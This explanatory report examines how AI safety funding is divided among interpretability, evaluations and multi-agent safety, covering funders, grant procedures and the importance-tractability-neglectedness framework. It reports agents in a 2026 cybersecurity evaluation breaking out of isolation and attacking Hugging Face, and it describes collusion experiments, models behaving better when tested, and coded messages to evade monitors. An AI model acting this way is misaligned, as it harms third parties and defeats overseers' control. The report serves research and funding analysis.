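# How AI safety research funding is divided among interpretability, evaluations and multi-agent work

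## What are the three research areas, and who pays for them?

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. It started in the 2000s as a small, mostly philosophical subject. Researchers now work in universities, non-profits, government institutes and the companies that build the models, and their funding comes from sources with quite different aims and rules.

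Three areas of AI safety research have overlapping sources of funding. *Interpretability* explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. *Evaluations* test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it has dangerous capabilities. *Multi-agent safety* is research on risks that arise when several AI systems interact with each other or with many people.

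### What each area does

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so its developers can see it lie or break into a computer without knowing what inside it caused the behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to find that cause. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, lists several lines of this work. In the most ambitious, called reverse engineering or mechanistic interpretability, researchers break the model into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and then alter a component to check that the behaviour changes as predicted. In a less ambitious line, researchers look inside the model for a single concept.

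Researchers often try to detect deception. They record the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes) while it gives honest answers and while it gives deliberately false ones, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe flags a new conversation when the activity resembles lying, even if the text looks innocent. The aim is to catch a model that behaves well under supervision while hiding what it is doing. But if most of the lies in the training set were about money, the probe may have learned to detect talk of money instead of lying.

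Evaluators mostly study a model from the outside, by testing its behavior. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers put the model in a practice network with some tools and a target, such as a protected file, and count how often it reaches the target. A model that succeeds could do the same for a criminal, so the result bears on whether a company should release it and with what safeguards. Other evaluations measure inclination rather than skill, such as whether a model cheats when cheating is easy.

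The tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act over many steps by running code or using other software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

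*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as pricing programs in a market, may collude. The paper argues that this work needs its own field because fixing each agent separately does not prevent group failures. Two agents can serve their owners faithfully and still clash because the owners' interests diverge. The paper reasonably explains that researchers had neglected the subject because groups of advanced agents were still rare and the simpler problem of making one agent safe remained unsolved. Such groups have become less rare since early 2025.

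### A test that belongs to two areas

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for collusion between agents in simulations of moving patients and resources between hospitals, assigning software tickets, and scheduling meetings. All the agents in a simulation share one stated objective, and the researchers can calculate the best result the group could have achieved. They open a private channel between two agents and compare the outcome with runs in which all the agents talk in public.

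They measure collusion in two ways. The first is regret, the extra reward an agent could have had by acting differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the pair with the private channel has less regret than the other agents, it has an advantage over them. For the second, another language model reads the conversations and scores them from zero to five for signs of collusion.

Across 19 models, with no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 and the conversation score rose by a point or more in only 2. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, each figure was 15. The uninstructed result is weaker than it may look, because any rise in advantage counted, and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a private channel gives the pair more room to talk as well as secrecy, and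 their design cannot fully separate the two. The instructed result is much clearer. The researchers also saw what they call "collusion on paper", where agents plot in their messages but often choose actions that do not carry out the plot, so someone who monitored only the messages would misjudge what happened.

*Colosseum* is both an evaluation and multi-agent safety research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation, and the US National Science Foundation helped pay for it. An analyst who files every grant under one heading has to choose between the two areas, and the choice changes the apparent size of both. Because multi-agent safety is the younger area, a few such choices can change its total considerably.

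Interpretability overlaps with evaluations too. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Arb Research lists suppressing this awareness inside the model as one use of interpretability, so that tests show how the model would act in ordinary use. A grant for that work pays for interpretability methods that are used to improve evaluations.

### The kinds of payer

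Philanthropy has funded AI safety the longest. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began funding the field in 2015, mainly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that the rewards for advancing AI go quickly to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. Competition therefore leads companies to spend too little on safety. A fund like this can support projects and whole organisations that will never earn money, but it cannot get access to an unreleased model if the company refuses.

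The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, which donors then pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Panels of recommenders judge the applications, and their membership changes from round to round. The fund can recommend charities in most countries and companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Independent researchers need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money on their behalf. In the 2026 round, a company could receive a grant or an investment.

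The Long-Term Future Fund was the usual source of small grants to individuals until it closed in 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to EA Funds, which housed it. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers gave three reasons for the closure: many other funders had arrived since 2017, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants that most excited them were often the hardest for the host charity to make. Payments to individuals, payments to companies and payments for work near politics all took a disproportionate amount of legal effort.

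Its successor at the same organisation, the Transformative AI Fund, still makes small early grants to individuals and new organisations. These grants rarely exceed a few hundred thousand dollars, which is too little to sustain a large laboratory. Part of the old fund's balance is being distributed through a new platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind the web forum LessWrong. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that donors on the platform can rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund.

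Governments employ researchers directly and also give grants. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models with its own staff and funds outside work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which The Living Library calls "the UK government's moonshot agency", was set up to back ambitious research. A government institute can maintain expertise that no customer pays for, but it can spend only within a remit that politicians set and may change. The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

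AI companies pay for a lot of safety research themselves. OpenAI, for example, has its own interpretability team. A company can fund work on models that nobody outside has seen, which is a large advantage in both interpretability and evaluations, but its own staff are not independent of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called in two outside groups. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that philanthropy was already supporting. It runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

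Companies also support outside researchers, sometimes with their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. These credits cover computing on Tinker but not salaries.

Venture investors buy shares in companies to make a profit, so they can finance safety tools that someone will pay for but have little reason to finance findings that everyone can use for free. Some have invested in interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that studies why models behave as they do, has Anthropic among its backers. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Such commercial interest affects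 whether a charitable grant is needed, whatever a funder thinks of interpretability as a subject.

Different kinds of funders sometimes fund research jointly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google's charitable arm and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that works on how AI systems cooperate. The terms, set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, rule out lobbying and allow for-profit companies to join projects as partners but not to lead them. Reviewers also consider "philanthropic fit", meaning whether a failure of markets or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely.

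The funders are less independent of one another than this variety suggests. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, and many newer donors work at AI companies. A crash in those companies' valuations could therefore shrink company budgets, venture funding and donations at the same time.

### What the next dollar would do

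The funders behind the joint call had already chosen multi-agent safety. Suppose another funder has $10 million and hasn't chosen an area. Its money can only pay for future work, so the funder needs to compare the three areas by *marginal return*, the good that the next dollar or the next researcher would do. This differs from *average return*, which is all the good an area has done divided by everything anyone has spent on it.

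The two can point in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, and "good" stands for whatever the funder cares about, in arbitrary units.

| Area | Spent so far | Good done so far | Average per $1 million | Good from the next $5 million | Good from the $5 million after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $100 million | 200 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Evaluations | $50 million | 90 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
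| Multi-agent safety | $10 million | 15 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Interpretability has the best record here, but new money would do the least good there, perhaps because other funders have already paid for its most promising projects. The next $5 million would do the most good in multi-agent safety, despite that area's having the worst record. The funder should not put all $10 million there, however, because splitting it equally between multi-agent safety and evaluations would yield 11.3 units (6.5 plus 4.8) instead of 11 (6.5 plus 4.5). In general, a funder does best by giving each successive portion of money to the area where it would achieve the most, and that area can change as the money is allocated.

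Real returns may not decline as smoothly as in the table. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says that money for a new project is often all-or-nothing, since a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs at all. Half that sum might achieve nothing. Returns in a young area may even rise for a while. One of the priorities in the joint call is shared testbeds, such as simulated marketplaces, where researchers can study groups of agents. A good testbed makes every later project that uses it cheaper, so the first few million dollars could raise the value of the next few million.

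Nobody can look up the last two columns of that table for the real areas, so funders use things they can count, such as people. The usual unit is the *full-time equivalent* (FTE), which is one person's full working time or several people's part time adding up to it. A student who spends half the week on evaluations and two engineers who each spend a quarter of theirs make one FTE. Such estimates are often rough. Arb Research puts the staff who adjust models' behaviour after their initial training at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", and the compilers of its review spent about two hours on each entry.

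Publications are easier to count. A *bibliometric indicator* is a number computed from publication records, such as a count of papers, citations or conference acceptances. *Colosseum* adds one paper to such a count. It has eight authors, who did not necessarily all work on it full time, and the model usage for all its experiments cost only about $2,000. Publication counts help show how much work an area already has, which is the starting point for estimating neglectedness, but they do not show how much one more researcher would add.

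## How do funders choose which research to support?

Funders cannot look up the marginal return of a grant, so they rely on people's judgement and a procedure for turning it into grants. The procedure affects how money is divided between interpretability, evaluations and multi-agent safety because it determines who decides the split and when. Some funders publish a list of subjects and let each subject's share depend on the applications they receive. Others pool the opinions of a panel, or commit the money to one area before anyone applies.

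### A list of wanted areas

A *request for proposals* (RFP) is a funder's public call that names the research it wants and invites applications. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened one in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas. It marked eight that the funder was especially eager to support and three in which proposals faced a higher bar.

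Open Philanthropy grouped the areas in its own way, but most of them fit the definitions of interpretability or evaluations well enough to sort.

| Kind of work | Entries in the call |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (6) | Using a model's internals for practical tasks (starred); monitoring internal activity with probes; finding the concepts a model represents; studying small "toy" models; benchmarks for interpretability methods; designing more transparent models (daggered) |
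| Evaluations (4) | Finding inputs that make a model competently pursue forbidden goals (starred); control evaluations (starred); patterns in what models choose to do; whether models can hide dangerous behaviour |
| Experiments close to evaluations (3) | Stress tests with deliberately planted flaws (starred); models that pretend to accept their training (starred); models that fool their human raters |
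| Other (8) | Alternatives to current safety training (starred); hidden meaning in models' reasoning and messages (starred); estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour (starred); erasing dangerous knowledge; moving reasoning into readable text; theory of what training produces; conceptual work on risk (daggered); new approaches to superintelligence (daggered) |

The classification of some entries is debatable. Work on estimating rare misbehaviour, for instance, uses a model's internals, but aims to get the benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand the model in detail. Which area looks like the funder's first choice depends on whether one counts entries or stars. Interpretability has six entries, one of them starred, while evaluations has four, two of them starred.

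No entry on Open Philanthropy's list was specifically about multi-agent safety. The closest was the one on hidden meaning, which includes models that send each other coded messages to get past a human monitor. Control evaluations are also close. In these, a red team plays an AI trying to sabotage its developers, and a blue team designs safeguards that should catch it while still getting useful work out of it. Such a test can reveal whether several AIs could collude against their overseers. But both topics concern AIs that escape one developer's control. A researcher who wanted to study agents with different owners, such as rival trading programs, would have had to propose a topic outside the list, and Open Philanthropy gave priority to applications within it.

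Open Philanthropy had just launched a separate call for improving capability evaluations, and the main list's entry on patterns in models' choices covered inclinations rather than skills. The main list therefore understates the funder's interest in evaluations.

The companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives reasons for many of the entries, and some of them are about neglect (TAIS stands for technical AI safety). Under hidden meaning, the funder wanted work on "encoded reasoning", where a model needs the hidden content to complete its task. For example, a model might store an intermediate result in its choice between "Sure" and "Alright" as an opening word. Open Philanthropy argued that most research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful had neglected this problem, and that it was both riskier and easier to fix than other kinds of unfaithfulness. This argument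 covers importance, neglectedness (how few resources a subject already receives) and tractability (how much progress more resources would bring).

Crowding, the fall in marginal return as more people or money enter an area, counted against some interpretability research. The most widely studied tool for finding the concepts a model represents is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Open Philanthropy noted that many researchers were already modifying sparse autoencoders and said it would rather fund substantially different methods. Crowding can therefore vary between methods within interpretability.

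The daggers mostly reflect doubts about tractability. According to the guide, designing more transparent models has historically "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the funder might also lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal. Open Philanthropy thought researchers had put little effort into aligning superintelligent systems, given the importance of the problem, but still gave new approaches a dagger because work on the subject had not made clear progress.

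None of these reasons is based on a count of researchers, papers or dollars. Staff consulted technical advisers when drawing up the list, and Open Philanthropy warned that it was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

Open Philanthropy asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest, which it aimed to answer within two weeks. It invited the more promising applicants to send their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would probably be enough, while a larger grant meant further discussion of the staff's main concerns. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within roughly two months of the application, and it paid only after legal checks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover anything from computing costs to founding a new research organisation.

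The call set no budget for any of the 21 areas, so the split depended on who applied. If forty good proposals had arrived on interpretability and only two on evaluations, interpretability would have received most of the money, regardless of which areas were starred. People tend to propose work in fields they already know, so an open call may reproduce the existing distribution of researchers unless the staff act to counter it.

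Funders can steer research by approaching researchers first, which is usually called *active grantmaking*. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team now does this alongside its requests for proposals (RFPs). MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, advertises fellowships with the team. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows may pitch neglected work to potential grantees, help to found organisations, or write a section of a future RFP. Writing an RFP usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside people. The resulting list of topics should be better informed than one that staff write from memory, although it still depends on whom they ask.

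### Pooling the judgement of a panel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses what it calls the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, called a marginal utility function, rather than voting on applications. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the recommenders and funders work with an app over a series of meetings until they settle on amounts, and the funders make the final decision.

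An example with invented figures shows how the curves determine grants. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to allocate, and each of three applicants could use up to $300,000. The table gives the value that each recommender places on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 9, 7, 4 | 1, 0, 0 |
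| Evaluations group | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Multi-agent project | 1, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 7 |

Ana and Ben take turns. At each turn, one of them gives $100,000 to the applicant where it would do the most good in their own view, taking account of what both have given so far. (Real software would use much smaller steps.)

Ana gives her first $100,000 to the interpretability lab, a grant she values at 9, and Ben gives his to the multi-agent project, a grant he values at 10. On the second turn they make the same choices, which Ana now values at 7 and Ben at 8. Ana values a third $100,000 for the lab at only 4, so she gives it to the evaluations group, where she values it at 6. Ben chooses the multi-agent project again, this time at a value of 7. The multi-agent project ends up with $300,000, the lab with $200,000 and the evaluations group with $100,000.

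Averaging the two opinions first would instead give the evaluations group $300,000, the multi-agent project $200,000 and the lab $100,000. Turn-taking puts the evaluations group at a disadvantage because both recommenders like it but neither likes it best. The fund intends this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so the results do not represent the group's average opinion. This could matter a lot for a young area, since one enthusiast on the panel may be enough to get it funded.

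Grants also depend on how much the funder trusts each recommender. Jaan Tallinn, who funds these rounds, draws similar curves for how useful it would be to defer to each one. If he gave Ana $400,000 and Ben $200,000, every applicant in the example would receive $200,000. The multi-agent project would lose a third of its grant even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

The size of an applicant's budget also affects how much funding it gets. Suppose a recommender assumes that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, from *v* for the first dollar to zero at *B* dollars. After the applicant has received *x* dollars, the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*B*). At $150,000, the next dollar is worth 25% of *v* for an applicant that can use $200,000, and 85% of *v* for one that can use $1 million. A recommender who assigns both applicants the same *v* will therefore give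 more to the one with the larger budget. That is sensible if that applicant has more good uses for the money, but it also rewards anyone who can make a big budget sound plausible.

Recommenders draw a separate curve for each application, so a large grant to one interpretability lab does not automatically lower the value of a grant to another, even if both labs would do much the same work. A recommender who wants to account for this overlap has to adjust the second curve by hand.

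In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. It also used a simulated recommender that held the average of everyone's curves, which partly offsets the bias against projects that many people like moderately. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, compared with an advance estimate of $10–20 million. The Freedom Track alone directed $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million.

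The panels often disagreed. The table shows their recommendations for four research organisations, in thousands of dollars.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
| Timaeus | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| ACS Research | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 706 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, received some support from every source. ACS Research, which studies systems of interacting humans and AIs, got nearly all its money from the Freedom Track. FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, got almost three quarters of its money from the simulated average.

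Results also swing from year to year. In 2024 Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside models during training, received all of its $343,000 from the main panel and none from the Freedom Track. ACS Research received $64,000 in 2024 and $706,000 in 2025. A change of recommenders doesn't explain that increase well, because the Freedom Track's two publicly named members were the same in both years. The track directed about four times as much money in 2025, and ACS Research's plans may have changed. Still, a single round is weak evidence of how much funding an area deserves.

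For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million. Half was for the main panel, and the rest was for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks and for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. None of the money was reserved for interpretability, evaluations or multi-agent safety, so all three had to compete with other kinds of AI work.

An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of reaching the recommenders. This grant is an advance that one of the fund's "speculators" must approve, and Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the speculators. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had received a Speculation Grant. We would also need to know how many applicants failed to get one to judge how much of the selection happens at this stage.

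### Money reserved for one area

Funders that use an open call or the S-process don't fix the split between research areas until applications are in. With a fund for a single area, they set that area's money aside in advance, so reviewers for a multi-agent fund, for example, compare multi-agent projects only with each other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) generally excludes work on making one AI serve one person, because the foundation thinks the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives. Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages. Internal and external reviewers chose a small number of them to write a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers' comments before the decision. Past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

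The foundation gave especially high priority to understanding and evaluating the abilities and inclinations of AI systems that are relevant to cooperation. Some money from a multi-agent fund therefore also pays for evaluations.

The joint multi-agent call of June 2026 offered grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and of $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, each lasting one or two years. If the partners spend the full $10 million, they could fund 10 grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn.

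The Cooperative AI Foundation credits three papers with inspiring the call for multi-agent research. Google DeepMind argues in one that highly capable AI may emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than from a single one. In another, ARIA makes the case for infrastructure that would let agents enter into contracts securely and without intermediaries. The third is the foundation's own report on multi-agent risks, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. All three came from organisations that then backed the call. That is no reason to think them wrong, and people who have studied a problem closely are often the first to see that it needs money. These organisations argue that multi-agent risks are serious and that markets will leave some of them unsolved, but that does not establish that the same $10 million would do less good in interpretability or evaluations.

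The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, limits its call to multi-agent security and lists topics within that field. Proposals on other multi-agent security topics are "held to a significantly higher bar", according to its *Request for Proposals*.

Schmidt Sciences funds all three areas, but through separate calls. Its main programme is broader than any one area, with evaluation among its central aims. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes among its goals a science of evaluation with "construct and predictive validity", meaning that tests measure what they are supposed to measure and that their results forecast how a system will behave in real use. An honesty test would lack both kinds of validity if, for instance, a model scored well because it had learned what honesty tests look like, and then deceived a customer.

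*Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* covered topics including the causes of misalignment, the oversight of superhuman systems and multi-agent risks in its 2026 call. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two funding tiers for projects of one to three years, one offering up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. The deadline was 17 May.

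*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a separate pilot programme for interpretability, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million for new methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. Schmidt Sciences' staff and external reviewers judge interpretability proposals on criteria such as scientific quality, feasibility and whether success would "materially advance AI interpretability", according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. When a funder runs separate calls, it largely fixes the balance between areas by deciding how much to put into each one. Reviewers of an interpretability proposal don't need to consider whether an evaluation would be a better use of the money.

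Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the foundation's research priorities as "informed by experts in academia, industry, and nonprofits", so the foundation, like Open Philanthropy, relied on consultation to choose its topics. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes proposals that match none of its questions exactly but clearly serve the same scientific aim, which leaves some room to correct its choices.

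### Government programmes

Governments can reserve money for an area in the same way. At ARIA, programme directors develop a thesis about what a technology needs and then fund teams to pursue it. The agency's Scaling Trust programme, part of a field of interest called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", grew out of the paper on contracts between agents that helped to inspire the joint call. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the programme's funding as open. ARIA therefore backs multi-agent work through both its own programme and the joint call, based on the same thesis.

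Not all public money for AI safety can be divided neatly among the three areas. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Safeguarded AI, a second programme in the same field, describes experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and in fitting technology to social institutions. Little of that is interpretability, evaluations or multi-agent safety in the usual sense.

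Britain's AI Security Institute has paid for outside research through several schemes. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy, gives grants for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. Open Philanthropy pointed its applicants to the institute's grants for systemic AI safety and to its bounty programme for new evaluations. With a bounty, the funder sets a task and pays for successful results instead of judging a plan in advance. This suits evaluations better than most interpretability research, because a funder can run a submitted test and see whether it works.

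### Where funders test for neglect

The Cooperative AI Foundation comes closest to publishing a test of neglectedness. It says it tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, though it acknowledges that this is often hard to judge. The one example it gives of such work is research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, which can usually attract other funding.

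The "philanthropic fit" criterion in the joint call has much the same purpose. Open Philanthropy applied a similar condition to one entry on its list, requiring proposals for training models to reason in readable text to go beyond what companies already had an incentive to do.

All these tests are about *counterfactual impact*, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. They apply to one proposal at a time, so a funder could judge every proposal perfectly and still have the wrong balance between areas. For example, an unusual interpretability project could pass easily even if interpretability as a whole were crowded, and a dull multi-agent project could fail even if hardly anyone studied that area.

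Coefficient Giving assesses importance, neglectedness and tractability together. MATS lists written assessments of all three, including interviews with outside experts, among the fellows' possible tasks. However, the assessments are for projects the team might start itself, and they rely on experts' opinions at least as much as on counts.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders need people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and several seem to have too few. The most direct evidence is that Open Philanthropy admitted it might lack the expertise to judge some of the subjects marked with a dagger. The Cooperative AI Foundation did not expect to have the capacity to give feedback to applicants it rejected at the first stage. The Long-Term Future Fund closed partly because of the pull of other work on its managers.

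Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS. The team offers fellows about as much freedom as newly hired grantmakers and lets them help lead grant investigations. This suggests that the team may be short of experienced staff, though it may simply regard the responsibility as good training.

This kind of shortage affects which research gets funded. At the grant sizes Open Philanthropy named, $40 million would pay for 800 of the smallest grants or 8 of the largest. A large grant takes longer to investigate, but surely not a hundred times as long, so a stretched team can move more money by making fewer, larger grants. Established organisations can use grants of that size. A young area made up of small projects, as multi-agent safety has been, is harder to fund this way, and a funder might pass it over even if it believed the marginal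 return there was higher.

Staff also find it easier to judge what they know. On the MATS page, both of Coefficient Giving's programme officers list interpretability among their subjects, and none of the team's four mentors lists evaluations or multi-agent safety. This fits the funder's own warning about familiarity and may help explain why interpretability had six entries in the 2025 call. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because five of those entries had no star. Grantmakers who know a field well can also be harder to impress, and the guide is blunt about how seldom interpretability methods had beaten simpler ones on practical tasks.

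Some funders use outside judgement to choose projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses changing panels, while the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences use external reviewers. In a small field, those reviewers will often know the applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation lets its own advisers and contractors apply for grants, and relies more heavily on external reviewers when they do.

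Funders can also share the work of selecting research. Schmidt Sciences manages the joint multi-agent call for all five partners, so they do not each have to build a team that understands the subject. This saves considerable effort, but an applicant whom the reviewers misjudge loses the chance of funding from all five at once.

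## What do importance, tractability and neglectedness measure?

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the marginal return. Funders estimate the three factors separately because that is easier than estimating the return directly.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses that version and explains it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

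### The formula

Importance is the good done for each share of a problem that people solve. Tractability is the share solved for each percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

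The share solved and the percentage increase cancel, leaving good per dollar. The equation is true by definition, so any mistake must come from the estimates. The estimates below are invented, and "good" is in arbitrary units.

| Area | Good from solving the whole problem | Share solved by 1% more resources | Resources so far | Good per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1,000 | 0.05% | $100 million | 0.50 |
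| Evaluations | 600 | 0.06% | $50 million | 0.72 |
| Multi-agent safety | 800 | 0.03% | $10 million | 2.40 |

In interpretability, a 1% increase in resources costs $1 million and solves 0.05% of a problem worth 1,000 units, a gain of 0.5 units. In multi-agent safety, a 1% increase costs $100,000 and gains 0.24 units, so $1 million would gain 2.4 units at the same rate. Multi-agent safety has the higher return per dollar, despite having the lowest tractability, because it has so few resources.

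That makes the answer very sensitive to the count of resources. Suppose companies had also spent $30 million on multi-agent safety for commercial reasons, and the analyst missed it. The area's true total would be $40 million and its return 0.6, which is below that of evaluations. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of the count and lowers tractability instead. Here that gives the same 0.6, because a 1% increase in direct spending raises the total by only 0.25% and solves a quarter as much of the problem. Both methods require the analyst to know about the $30 million.

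An area's scores also depend on how an analyst defines it. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Estimates of importance and resources have to cover the same problem. Someone could make multi-agent safety look misleadingly good by counting only the money spent on collusion between language models, then crediting that work with preventing all the harm that groups of AI systems might do.

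80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. An area with $100 million a year gets 6 for neglectedness, and one with $10 million gets 8. 80,000 Hours treats a comparison between two problems as more of a close call when their total scores differ by three points or less, a factor of about 32. It applies the framework to problems as far apart in funding as global health, with about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, with less than $100 million. In the invented table, the best area beats the worst by less than five to one, which is too close to settle with these scores by 80,000 Hours' standard.

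### Logarithmic returns

Tractability can change as an area grows. The formula becomes much simpler if it stays constant, so that 1% more resources always solves the same share of the problem. Write *I* for importance, *R* for the resources already present, and *T* for the share solved per unit increase in the natural logarithm of *R*. (A 1% increase is about 0.01 of such a unit, so interpretability's 0.05% becomes *T* = 0.05.) Then

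good done = *I* × *T* × ln *R* + a constant

and the marginal return is the slope of this curve:

marginal return = *I* × *T* ÷ *R*

Every doubling of resources now does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million, at a tenth of the cost.

A large grant therefore achieves less than the table's last column suggests. Ten million dollars for multi-agent safety would bring 24 × ln 2, or 16.6 units, instead of 24. The same grant would bring 6.6 units in evaluations or 4.8 in interpretability. Multi-agent safety would have the highest marginal return until its resources reached about $33 million, when that return would fall to 0.72.

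Under logarithmic returns, the best overall split is in proportion to *I* × *T*, because that makes the marginal returns equal. Here the ratio is 50 to 36 to 24, so a funder who could reassign all $160 million would put about $73 million into interpretability, $52 million into evaluations and $35 million into multi-agent safety. Interpretability would remain the largest area even though an extra dollar does the least good there at present. Neglectedness helps show which way to move from the present split, but it doesn't affect what the best split is.

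Cotton-Barratt argues that research fields should behave roughly like this. He assumes that a field has many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, a field might have 30 equally valuable problems: ten that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 each and ten that cost $1 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest would solve the first ten for $100,000, the next ten for $1 million and the last ten for $10 million.

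Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, where they know nothing and work on every problem at once. One spreadsheet had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return. In the spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few problems remained and each got more of the effort. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

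*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* argues that someone who has no idea how hard a single problem is should use a probability distribution that looks the same at every scale. After *R* dollars have failed to solve the problem, this leads to a Pareto distribution, under which the next dollar has an *α*/*R* chance of solving it. The constant *α* has to be estimated from experience with other problems.

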